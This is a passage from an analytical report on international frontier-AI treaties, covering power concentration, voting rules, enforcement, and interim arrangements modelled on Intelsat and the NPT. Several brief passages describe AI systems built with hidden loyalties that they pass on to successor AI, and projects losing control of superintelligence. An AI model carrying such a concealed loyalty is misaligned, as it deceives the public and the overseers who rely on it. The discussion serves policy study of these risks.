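The convention's exemptions remove most of what a treaty on frontier AI would have to cover. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments must address the risks from private companies but may do so by means other than applying the convention's own rules. A company in a member state could therefore train a model a hundred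 times larger than any today, and the convention would normally not apply until the company released it.

One clause requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government makes that judgment alone, and the clause applies to how people use a system, regardless of how much computing went into it.

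Every existing party would have to agree before the Council of Europe could invite China to join its AI treaty. The United States has signed the treaty, and if it ratified, it could block China's invitation on its own.

### The United Nations bodies

Only the United Nations includes almost every country from the start. In August 2025, a General Assembly resolution adopted by consensus created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. It publishes a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities and risks, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for all 193 member states, which the resolution scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make binding rules.

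The consensus broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members with 117 states in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats objected that governing AI was not the UN's business. Americans can still sit on the panel, but their government has no stake in its findings.

The panel could help by changing how likely governments think a loss of control is, an effect that votes do not measure. In the examples in earlier sections, whether a government joined a treaty depended heavily on that judgment. A government that distrusts American and Chinese laboratories might believe a panel with experts from its own region. Climate science has a similar body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its first report came out in 1990, two years before states adopted the UN climate convention, though that convention set no binding limits on emissions.

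### One system or rival groups?

| Agreement | Members | Legal force | What it covers | Can others join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China statements and dialogue | Two | Political | Human control of nuclear weapons; exchange of views; incident channel | No procedure |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, by China's count | Treaty; China has ratified | Cooperation and capacity building | Yes; China invites more |
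| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | Treaty, not yet in force | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Outsiders only after entry into force, with every party's consent |
| UN panel and dialogue | All UN members | None | Scientific assessment and discussion | Already open to all |

These agreements cover different subjects, so they could be layers of one system. A country could follow the European rules on human rights, get technical help from Shanghai, read the UN panel's reports and hear about accidents through a wider version of the American-Chinese channel. The rules don't conflict, partly because there are few of them. Serbia belongs to the Council of Europe and also signed the Shanghai agreement. The UN Secretary-General attended the signing, which suggests he didn't see the new organisation as a competitor.

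Judging by membership, today's AI agreements look more like two camps than the beginnings of a universal agreement. The United States signed the European convention, stayed out of the Shanghai organisation and voted against the UN panel. China founded the Shanghai organisation, supports a large role for the UN and can't yet join the European convention. Klein and Patrick warned that states unhappy with one institution may set up another, and China's new organisation fits that description fairly well. The split would begin to do harm if either camp supplied chips and models only to countries that stayed out of the other, or if the Shanghai organisation wrote model-testing standards that differed from Western ones. In the second case, inspectors for a later treaty would have to reconcile two sets of tests before comparing results.

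A universal limit would need to include the United States and China, as their bilateral talks do, and be open to other countries, as the other bodies are. No current agreement does both. A promise can still be extended to more countries, however. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions. China joined them in 2024 through a statement with President Biden, without a treaty, a secretariat or a vote. The promise was easy to extend because none of the four countries had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector.

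## Would such a treaty concentrate power?

A treaty among a few states could prevent a catastrophe and still leave its founders with lasting power over everyone else. They could keep control of the rules and the best AI, police other states and take most of the economic gains. Leaders in the founding states could also turn AI, or the treaty's own powers, against their citizens. The extent of these risks depends largely on whether the treaty halts frontier AI development or has its members pursue it jointly.

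### Control of the rules

Any treaty that starts small gives its founders an advantage, because newcomers have to accept or refuse a text that already exists. The advantage lasts if the founders also control amendments, as the United States and China would through the Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The risk of concentrating power is smallest with a coalition of middle powers, which couldn't force its rules on the two countries with most of the compute.

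Under the US-China draft, the council members would also know more than anyone else. A government would have to report every training run above 10²² FLOP in advance and hand over all the training code. The Technical Body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a South Korean company wanted to train a medium-sized model, its code would go to the governments of the two countries where its strongest competitors are based. South Korea would have no right to see those competitors' code in return.

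Either council member could apparently also block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, since these inspections need the council's consensus. Other members could only request one. The council would invite these members to a conference every three years to review how the agreement was working, but the draft doesn't let the conference change anything.

### Votes and actual control

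A country's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. A joint project might, for example, have one large member with 52 votes and four small ones with 12 each. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure each member's power. In their method, members join in support of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The member whose votes carry the total over the threshold is decisive, and a member's power is the share of possible orders in which it is decisive.

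Under a simple majority, the small members' 48 combined votes cannot pass a proposal without the large member or block one it supports. The large member therefore has all the power.

Under a two-thirds rule, the large member can block any proposal but needs two allies to pass one, since 52 + 12 = 64 is too few and 52 + 24 = 76 is enough. It is decisive if it joins third, fourth or fifth, which happens 60 percent of the time. If a proposal also needs support from two thirds of the members (four of the five), the large member needs three allies and is decisive only if it joins fourth or fifth.

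| Rule | Power of the large member | Power of each small member |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0% |
| Two thirds of the votes | 60% | 10% |
| Two thirds of the votes and of the members | 40% | 15% |

Even the strictest of these rules protects the small members only if the project cannot act without a vote. If releasing a model requires two thirds of the votes, any three of the small members can block the release. But if stopping a release that staff have already scheduled requires two thirds, the large member alone can prevent the others from stopping it.

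In the American-led project, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that other countries would influence only a few decisions, while the United States would "call the shots day to day". By the time a major decision came to a vote, American officials could already have chosen the staff, the research priorities and the options to be voted on.

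Votes also count only as long as members obey the result. If Washington lost a vote but kept a working copy of the model, it would be breaking the treaty but would still have the AI. Physical control could also favour the smaller founders. They would each hold less than 2 percent of the equity, on average, but Forethought proposes giving their leaders access to the data centres' shutdown switches. If each leader could use them alone, a country with almost no votes could stop the whole project. The switches would then give hackers and blackmailers nine targets.

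### Keeping the most advanced AI

A halt would stop everyone from training large models, but countries that already had them could keep using them. Under the US-China draft, a state without a model trained on more than 10²⁴ FLOP could not train one while the halt lasted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly distinguished the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from all others. Those five promised to negotiate disarmament, but the US-China draft contains no promise by the leading countries to give up their existing models.

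A halt would still stop the leaders from extending their advantage through larger training runs. A conditional treaty would do the same later, perhaps after the gap had become much wider. The joint project is the most worrying design here, because it would deliberately build AI far more advanced than anyone else's and let its founders decide who could use it.

### When a project could become a world government

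Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes this worry to its limit. It argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, meaning that it would decide what happened to the world even though nobody had given it the authority to do so. The argument has five premises:

1. The project can make its AI behave as it intends.
2. The project's governing board has the final word on what the AI should do, including when its written instructions are unclear or need to change.
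3. AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows. Forethought calls this an intelligence explosion.
4. Superintelligence gives the project enough power to dominate every other state.
5. Nobody else stops the project or obtains its AI in time.

If all five hold, the project could give some of its power away, for example by publishing its models, but it would not have to. Forethought imagines the project automating more than 99 percent of the economy, building an army very quickly, disarming rivals without bloodshed and taking control of resources in space, though it calls these possibilities speculative.

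Scher and colleagues doubt the first premise, since nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliable. If they are right, the danger from a joint project is that nobody would control the AI. Whether the premises about the intelligence explosion hold depends on how fast it is, how long it lasts, and how much outside help it needs. A project that could improve its AI through software alone might leave everyone else behind before they could react. If the project needed new chips every few months, the countries that made the chips could bargain with it or stop it.

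Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could watch it and take it over. A government project has no such supervisor. Other countries could still threaten war, or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment, unless they received a copy of the model.

Forethought acknowledges that these threats would work less well against a coalition that already included the chip-producing countries. An international project could therefore be more likely than an American one to end up ruling the world. The countries that would restrain the United States from inside the project could no longer oppose the project as outsiders.

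Forethought favours the coalition anyway, because it thinks several governments are much less likely than one to set up a dictatorship. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), a longer version on a discussion forum, illustrates this with a simple model. The model assumes a 20 percent chance that the leader of a democratic country at any given time would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate to succeed, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2 to the power *n*, which is 0.16 percent for four leaders.

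The model assumes that the leaders' characters are independent, but authoritarian movements tend to spread across borders. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a bad period in which each leader has a 65 percent chance of being dangerous, and that in normal times each has a 15 percent chance. The average is still 20 percent. But the chance that all four are dangerous is now

0.1 × 0.65⁴ + 0.9 × 0.15⁴ ≈ 1.8 percent

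This is eleven times higher than the original result, though still far below 20 percent. In a comment on the forum version, Ebenezer Dukakis makes the related objection that people often agree more with foreigners who share their politics than with opponents at home, so the member democracies could turn into one political arena and fail together. The value of *n* also depends on the voting rules. If a simple majority is enough and one country has 52 percent of the votes, *n* is 1.

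Some invented numbers illustrate what the coalition would gain and lose. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a large enough intelligence explosion, a 60 percent chance that the project could then control its AI, and a 50 percent chance that nobody would stop an American project. The chance of an American world government is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance of a dangerous leader, the chance of a world dictatorship is 2.4 percent. If a coalition had a 70 percent chance of not being stopped, the chance of a world government would rise to about 17 percent, but the chance of a dictatorship would fall to only 0.3 percent.

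By this reasoning, a coalition greatly reduces the risk of the worst outcome but makes it somewhat more likely that a few countries end up ruling everyone else. Canada and Indonesia would probably disagree about whether that is a good trade.

The third premise does not hold during a halt. But Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once a globally monitored AI project existed and other conditions were met. Governments would then face the question of who controls the project again, although they would have had years to answer it. They might also require progress on preventing the concentration of power before lifting the halt.

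### Policing other states

The power to police others matters most under a halt, since a halt has to apply everywhere. The US-China draft would let members attack data centres as a last resort, including those in states that never joined the treaty or had left it. The attacking state would be the first to judge whether the evidence justified an attack.

Enforcement would probably fall hardest on weak countries. If Chile and India each trained a model twice the permitted size, the council might threaten Chile with an air strike but would negotiate with India, which has nuclear weapons. Chile would have good reason to regard this as unfair, since both countries would have broken the same rule.

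The joint project would rely on trade for enforcement. It could declare a country no longer in good standing and cut it off from all AI-related commerce. Exclusion would be a nuisance if such commerce made up 2 percent of the country's economy, but it could bring down the government if AI ran the country's hospitals, banks and power stations. As countries came to depend more on AI, the same penalty would give the founders more power each year, even if nobody changed the treaty. A conditional treaty could lead to either kind of policing, depending on how its members chose to enforce the halt once it began.

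### Collecting the gains

The joint project would also bring its founders the largest economic gains, since members would share its profits in proportion to what they invested. If it earned $10 trillion a year, the United States would receive 52 percent, or about $15,300 for each American. Countries in good standing would share 10 percent, half split equally and half by population. If all 190 or so countries qualified, each would get $2.6 billion from the equal half and about $61 per person from the other. That comes to roughly $63 for each person in India and more than $260,000 for each person in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 inhabitants.

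The United States would have paid 52 percent of the costs, and people everywhere would benefit from cheaper medicines and services. But profits from a project that replaced most human work would be more like the income of a whole economy than the return on an ordinary investment. A country that had lost its jobs and tax revenue to the project would need far more than $63 a person.

A halt would bring much smaller gains, but some companies would profit because they could keep selling access to large models trained before the treaty, while the law would forbid anyone to train a larger competitor. Scher and colleagues expect their agreement to impose costs on industry, which is surely true overall, but these companies could be an exception. A treaty could address this by taxing the models it protected or regulating their prices. Middle powers without frontier models of their own would gain little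 in either way.

### Leaders and their own citizens

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country. To take or hold power today, a would-be dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. Once AI can do their work, refusing will no longer stop the dictator.

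Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could concentrate power. A head of government could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that were openly loyal to him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appeared to serve the public, and those systems could pass it on to the AI they helped develop. Or a few people could get sole access to AI that was exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

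A joint project makes sole access more likely, because one organisation would hold the most capable AI. But engineers and officials from several countries would work on the same systems, and they might notice a secret loyalty that a national project would miss. They could do much less about a president who used the project's AI to replace his own country's generals. The treaty would have to forbid this, and other members would have to be willing to cut off the access of a president who did it anyway.

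A halt that came early enough could prevent AI from becoming able to replace an army. But governments can already use existing AI for mass surveillance, and enforcing the halt would give them new powers. In the US-China draft, each member would have an agency that tracked researchers in fields close to the forbidden ones and punished those who broke the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A government that wanted to watch scientists, or their friends in the opposition, could claim that the treaty required it.

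*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" to AGI. In this view, people are free only where the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by making the state too good at surveillance and control or too weak compared with others who have AGI. A treaty that kept advanced AI in government hands would reduce the danger of a weak state but increase the danger of a despotic one.

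### The alternatives could be worse

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, but they expect power to become much more concentrated without it. They argue that if developers keep racing and one of them succeeds in controlling a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would prevent this. It would also end the lead of the United States, the state best placed to dominate the others.

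The estimate of one to ten people is a judgment about how companies work, and it assumes that one developer gets far ahead. If four companies reached superintelligence within a few weeks of each other, they might keep each other in check. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a forum essay that deliberately presents only one side, describes the dangers of a single project gaining a decisive advantage. But it accepts that high safety standards may be harder to agree on when there are many developers.

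Forethought has reached different conclusions about centralisation. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western efforts into one is probably harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. Forethought's proposal for a joint project tentatively calls such a project the most desirable option that is politically feasible. The two views are easier to reconcile when the alternatives are considered, because a coalition would concentrate power less than a project run by the United States alone, but more than several regulated companies would.

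Suppose the risk of a dictatorship is 15 percent with a purely American project, 6 percent with a coalition and 4 percent with regulated companies. If *p* is the chance that the alternative to a coalition is the American project, the coalition is safer when

15*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 6

which is true when *p* is above about 18 percent. Forethought thinks the American government would probably take over a successful private project anyway, in haste and without other countries, so it would put *p* well above that. Someone who trusted the courts and Congress to keep AI in private hands might put it lower and prefer no joint project at all.

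Another reader of the forum version, writing as damc4, doubts that government control is safer than private control, because elections and courts have never had to restrain officials who could gain so much power so quickly. The reader suggests spreading control by training AI on many small computers owned by many people. But Scher and colleagues want to prevent training spread across unmonitored computers, because inspectors couldn't find it.

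A universal body could also become oppressive, even if every state had a say, because it would have the power to inspect every data centre and punish every state. Its victims would have nowhere to go. Forethought points to a survey in 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join a joint project, the figure was 31 percent. This is only weak evidence about a world body, because people who would like a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one, and the survey didn't cover China or Russia.

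Forethought also argues that universal membership would add fairly little. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion is an increase of only one. The nine founding countries of its project have about 760 million inhabitants, fewer than one in ten people alive. Admitting everyone else would add more than seven billion people, about ten times as many. Forethought counts in orders of magnitude because it cares most about including a variety of moral views among those who decide. The number of people left out seems at least as important for someone who has to live under the rules without a vote.

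### Safeguards that could survive a shift in power

Many safeguards work only while the members are roughly as strong as they were when they signed. The founders could make generous promises to outsiders today and ignore those promises once they had superintelligence. A good safeguard either gives other countries something before then or makes it harder for any one country to build superintelligence alone.

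Supermajorities help if they apply to the right decisions. The treaty should require two thirds of the votes to start or continue something dangerous, and far fewer to stop it. It should also set the threshold at two thirds of all shares, including companies' nonvoting ones. Otherwise, if companies bought all the shares on sale in Forethought's project, the United States alone could have two thirds of the votes.

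Seats on the council would give other states a say before a crisis. The US-China draft would let the council invite selected members to join its debates, but not to vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an executive council of 41 members, elected by region for two-year terms. A council of that size might be too slow to adjust a training ceiling. The United States and China could keep the power to tighten the ceiling quickly, while a larger council decided on inspections, appointments and the use of force, the powers other countries have most reason to fear.

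Forethought argues that sharing the benefits makes outsiders less likely to steal the project's models or attack its data centres. But a country that rents access to AI depends on the owner, who can cut it off. Money, trained staff and equipment are harder to take back. Copies of advanced models would give a country more independence, but they would also spread the danger the treaty is meant to contain. The treaty could keep the founders from charging monopoly prices by limiting the joint project to training a basic model and requiring it to license that model to competing companies, which would build and sell the products.

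Sovereignty guarantees are the clearest example of a promise that may not last. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A founder with superintelligence could break the similar promise in Forethought's draft treaty just as easily.

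The draft's more promising idea is to put limits on the AI itself. The project could train its models not to be loyal to any single country or person. A president who wanted to use them for conquest would have to retrain them first, which would take time and leave evidence. This works only if engineers can make the limits reliable and inspectors can detect a secret loyalty, and nobody can yet guarantee either.

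Inspectors protect weaker states only if the strongest ones can't dismiss them. In the US-China draft, the council appoints the head of the Technical Body for four years, can reappoint him once, and can remove him at any time. José Bustani, the first head of the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, lost his post in April 2002 after the United States campaigned against him, although the members had re-elected him unanimously two years earlier. An international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful, but he didn't get the job back. The inspectors would be more independent if their head served a single longer term and could be removed only for misconduct that an outside court had confirmed.

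Someone other than the attacker should apply the US-China draft's limits on the use of force. States outside the dispute could review each attack, and the attacker could owe compensation if its evidence proved false. Scher and colleagues also mention a possible limit on the two leading countries. Each could install switches in the other's data centres that could permanently shut down the chips. Giving a third group of countries the same power would protect the rest of the world if the two leading countries broke the treaty together.

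Protecting citizens from their own leaders also requires domestic rules. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments and companies bar AI systems from helping with coups, have outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and share access to the most powerful systems among several institutions. A treaty could require its members to take these steps, for example by giving parliaments and courts access to the same systems as the executive. It could also protect more whistleblowers. The US-China draft protects people who report violations of the agreement or risks of human extinction, but it would not clearly protect an official who revealed that a government was using the treaty's monitoring to track journalists.

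## Does calling the treaty temporary make it more legitimate?

Outsiders might tolerate rules they had no part in writing if those rules were due to end soon. Supporters of a small first treaty could therefore present it as a stopgap until every state can help write a replacement. Whether that would make the treaty more legitimate depends on what legitimacy means and on whether the replacement ever comes.

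### What gives an institution the right to rule

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which means the right to make rules and to penalize breaking them or reward following them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right. Suppose the United States and China convinced most governments that their council would dissolve in five years, while privately planning to keep it. The council would have sociological legitimacy but a poor claim to normative legitimacy.

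A legitimate institution gives people a reason to follow a rule even if they doubt that rule, much as a club member follows rules she has agreed to. Buchanan and Keohane don't require a legitimate institution to be fully just, because people disagree about justice and because progress toward justice needs working institutions.

They reject several simpler tests of legitimacy. The consent of states isn't enough, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to confer. The consent of democracies is worth more, but a weak democracy may have no real choice. For example, it has to join the World Trade Organization to take part effectively in the world economy. A country that would lose its supply of AI chips by refusing a treaty would be in the same position, so its signature would be weak evidence that it accepted the terms. Global democracy isn't feasible,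 because the world lacks the political community and institutions for it.

Buchanan and Keohane's own standard begins with a strong presumption that an institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. It should also avoid serious human rights violations, deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly improve on, and broadly do what it claims. Outsiders must be able to get the information they need to judge it and to challenge its goals. Being accountable to somebody isn't enough. They point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

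A treaty between the United States and China would do badly on consent, since only one of its two founders is a democracy and dozens of other democracies would have to live with the result. It would do well on benefits if the danger is real. Promising that the treaty is temporary would add a way for it to fail the test of doing what it claims, because founders who extended their own powers would be breaking their word as well as excluding others.

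Buchanan and Keohane allow that, in an emergency, an institution that fails one or two of their substantive conditions might still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, having no institution would be bad enough, and the institution has the resources and political will to correct the fault. They don't extend this exception to missing consent, but people who argue for an interim treaty effectively do, and they offer the end date as evidence of the will to correct the fault.

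### The argument for an interim treaty

That argument has three premises:

1. Getting every state's consent would take longer than the danger allows.
2. Outsiders can reasonably accept a short exclusion.
3. The promised end is credible.

Forethought also wants its joint project to have explicitly interim rules, but mainly for a different reason. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that designing a world government for the period after AGI is very hard, and that people will do it much better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. They would also fix each country's share of the votes, so that no country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. Those shares could become badly out of proportion to population, which gives MacAskill and Hadshar another reason to replace the first arrangement. Both reasons concern the quality of the eventual design, and they could be correct even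 if the replacement gave outsiders no more power than they had before.

The premise that there is too little time to get consent seems right if "consent" means that every government has to sign before anything happens. But urgency only justifies the founders acting first. It doesn't justify excluding other states from talks on a replacement, or waiting five years to start those talks, since the founders could open them on the day the interim treaty took effect.

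The exclusion may also be long. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the interim rules could last until 2035 if the project built AGI in 2030, or until 2045 if AGI came in 2040 or later, or never. The US-China draft sets no such limit. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), the council that can change the agreement consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. The halt could last for decades, because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

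However, the halt and the two-member council don't have to end together. A treaty could keep its training ceiling for thirty years and still give other states votes after three. The limits might have to last because of the technical problem, but that isn't a reason for only two governments to control them.

Outsiders would also have to accept more than a delay in joining. Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, members would help, or at least not impede, measures to prevent dangerous development in states that never signed. Obeying the treaty's rules for five years under threat of sanctions or sabotage is much more to ask of a country than waiting five years to join, and it needs a better justification than a request for patience.

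A time limit can apply to the founders' privileges rather than the whole treaty. *Harnessing AI*, a proposal on Guerreschi's website, would give states that join early "significant temporary economic and voting advantages". Any state could claim these advantages by joining in time, so they would reward early commitment without choosing the members in advance.

### Does a stopgap weaken the demand for something better?

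The founders could use a promised conference as an excuse, telling any excluded government that complained that its turn was coming. Their own voters might also lose interest once the immediate danger had passed. The partial test ban of 1963 had a somewhat similar effect, since protests faded after the tests moved underground.

Critics of AI treaties don't seem to have made this objection to temporary arrangements in particular. Guerreschi comes closest with his claim, discussed earlier, that states will refuse strict rules they did not fully help to define. He was objecting to a treaty written by the United States and China, whether permanent or temporary. In his later appeal for funding, he supports a treaty led by those two countries, provided it reduces the global concentration of power and wealth, and he doesn't discuss an end date.

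A good answer to this objection is that a written promise gives outsiders a date and a text to hold the founders to, which they wouldn't have under a permanent treaty. How much this helps depends on whether founders keep such promises, and in at least one important case they did.

### Intelsat, where the promise was kept

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's project, built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) describes how Intelsat's interim agreement led to a more equal one.

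In 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into space, and President John F. Kennedy wanted a quick American success. The United States was ahead in communications satellites and hoped to use them to win influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop AT&T, which dominated American international telephone calls, from building a private system that would serve mainly rich countries. In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with some directors appointed by the president, to build a global satellite system with other nations.

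Within a month, the US government had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would stall at the UN. They also expected developing countries to demand one vote per nation, while the United States wanted votes weighted in its own favour. The claim that a universal negotiation would take too long was probably true, but it also suited the United States' aim of securing weighted votes.

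European governments negotiated as a bloc to increase their bargaining power. The United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. They all signed the interim agreements in August 1964, two years after the act of Congress.

Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. New members diluted everyone's share, but the rules kept the American share from falling below 50.5 percent. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed another 12.5 percent of the votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members were still deadlocked after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so with their support the United States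 could overrule all of Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The Europeans accepted these terms largely because the interim agreements included a promise to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would put Europe in a stronger position later. American negotiators knew they had to make promises about the future to get control now, and they tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

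The promise required the US government to convene a conference. The permanent organisation had to give all its parties a part in setting policy and be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. The permanent rules were meant to take effect by 1970, but the interim agreement would stay in force until they did.

The conference opened in February 1969. Delegates made slow progress until Japan and Australia offered a compromise in 1970, and a working group spent the rest of that year turning it into a draft. Delegates agreed on the text in May 1971. It took effect in February 1973, three years late, after the interim arrangement had lasted eight and a half years.

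Under the new rules, the United States could hold no more than 40 percent of the votes, however much it used the system. Each country had one vote in a new assembly. COMSAT lost its role as manager of the system after a transition that ended in 1979. The United States had wanted to keep the ban on separate regional systems, but the new agreements included a procedure for setting them up.

So the United States, Intelsat's dominant founder, gave up its majority, even though the old terms would have continued if it had stalled. By then it had less to lose, because Intelsat had chosen the type of satellite the United States wanted and had achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. In Hadshar's account, the United States traded long-term influence for speed and control over the early decisions. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them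 on their territory.

The bargain worked because time favoured Europe, which could therefore wait, and the comparison with AI is weakest on this point. If AGI makes the leading country steadily more dominant, that country will have less reason to honour the deal, and Hadshar acknowledges that the United States may then be unwilling to make the trade. She also leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments once one of them had a decisive advantage.

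This should also change what outsiders ask for. The Netherlands and Taiwan have a strong bargaining position now because the United States can't replace their chip industries, but that position would be much weaker once the United States owned enough chips to build AGI without them. A country that is about to lose bargaining power should want votes and equipment before it signs, and should place little value on a conference ten years later.

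### The treaty that lost its time limit

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also started as a superpower draft with a fixed term, but it later became permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, and in August 1967 they presented identical drafts. These required every state without nuclear weapons to promise never to acquire them, but mentioned disarmament by the nuclear powers only in the preamble.

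Other members of the committee got this changed over the following months. Article VI of the final text requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions. Outsiders had more influence on the text than the superpowers' first draft suggests, but the duties remained very unequal. States without the bomb had to accept inspectors, while the five states with it had to negotiate, with no deadline or numerical targets.

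The superpowers had also wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Italy, West Germany and others were unwilling to accept such terms forever, so the negotiators compromised on 25 years. After that, a majority of the parties would decide whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but they could not choose to end it immediately.

The conference met in New York in April and May 1995, 25 years after the treaty entered into force. The meeting was the non-nuclear states' best opportunity to demand disarmament in return for renewal. Indonesia and about ten other countries proposed extending the treaty for 25 years at a time, which would have preserved some of that leverage. But the United States and its allies had been lobbying for months, and more than a hundred states sponsored a Canadian proposal for an indefinite extension. The president of the conference, Jayantha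 Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, declared that a majority existed, and the parties adopted the extension without a vote.

In return, the non-nuclear states received political commitments to finish a full test ban by 1996, make reviews of the treaty more demanding, and work toward a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone doesn't exist.

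All five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons and are modernising them. Many non-nuclear states feel they gave up their leverage for promises, and this resentment was one of the main reasons for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Indian officials, whose country never joined the 1968 treaty, have called the system "nuclear apartheid". Review conferences in 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, although disputes over the Middle East and Ukraine contributed to those failures as much as disputes over disarmament did.

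It isn't clear that the non-nuclear states could have done much better in 1995. Most of them relied on the treaty to stop their neighbours from building bombs, so letting it expire would have hurt them too. Despite their resentment, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the treaty still provides a large benefit that no obvious alternative could, but the nuclear powers' record on Article VI makes it harder to argue that the treaty works as promised.

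### Who gains if the talks fail?

Intelsat's founders and the nuclear powers had both agreed to a later conference, but only Intelsat's founders gave up control. Agreeing to a conference does little by itself to determine whether founders will do so. Suppose, for example, that the founders of an AI treaty get 10 if the interim treaty continues, 6 if a universal treaty succeeds it, and 4 if it lapses without a replacement.

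If the interim treaty continues when the talks fail, the founders get 10 from failure and 6 from the successor, so they block the successor. If it lapses, failure leaves them with only 4, so they accept the successor. The conference, the delegates and the proposed successor are the same in both cases, so the different default explains the founders' different choice.

A deadline works only if the founders believe in it, however. They might expect a last-minute extension, as often happens in trade talks. If *p* is the chance that others will agree to one, blocking the successor is worth

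10*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

This is more than 6 when *p* is above one third. Outsiders may well give in, because they could suffer most from a lapse. Suppose they get 3 under the interim treaty, 6 under a successor and 1 if AI development resumes without limits. If the treaty is about to expire and no successor has been agreed, they would prefer an extension to a lapse. The founders know this, so they can wait. The non-nuclear states had a similar problem in 1995.

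Progress in AI could also remove the pressure on the founders to agree to a successor by making a lapse more attractive to them. If better AI raised the value of a lapse from 4 to 12, they would prefer it both to a successor worth 6 and to continuing the interim treaty, which is worth 10. If the value instead rose by 1 a year, it would reach 6 after two years. A deadline before then would push the founders toward a successor, but a five-year deadline would come three years too late.

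The figure of 12 is based on the assumption that the founders expect to keep control of what they build. A government that took the danger seriously would value a world without limits much less, so deadlines are most reliable with the governments that need them least.

Forethought's draft doesn't specify what would happen if the members missed their deadline. The interim rules would presumably continue, which would suit the United States, the largest shareholder. The United States would also have enough votes to block the other members from replacing those rules by amendment.

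### Preparing for the last day

A fixed end date is also dangerous because members can prepare to race once the treaty expires. In the trade example used earlier, a state earned 10 a year while both sides complied, 15 in a year when it cheated, and 4 a year after its partners retaliated. In the treaty's final year, a state need not fear later retaliation, so it earns 15 by cheating and 10 by complying. If both sides expect to cheat in the final year and get 4 each, a state that cheats a year earlier earns 15 + 4 = 19 over the two years, while one that complies earns 10 + 4 = 14. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

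Governments rarely think this mechanically, and a good chance of renewal gives them a reason to keep complying. They may still prepare for an AI treaty's expiry without breaking its rules. Knowing the end date, a member could build power stations, train engineers and stockpile data centre parts. Its rivals would see this and do the same, even if all of them would have preferred an extension.

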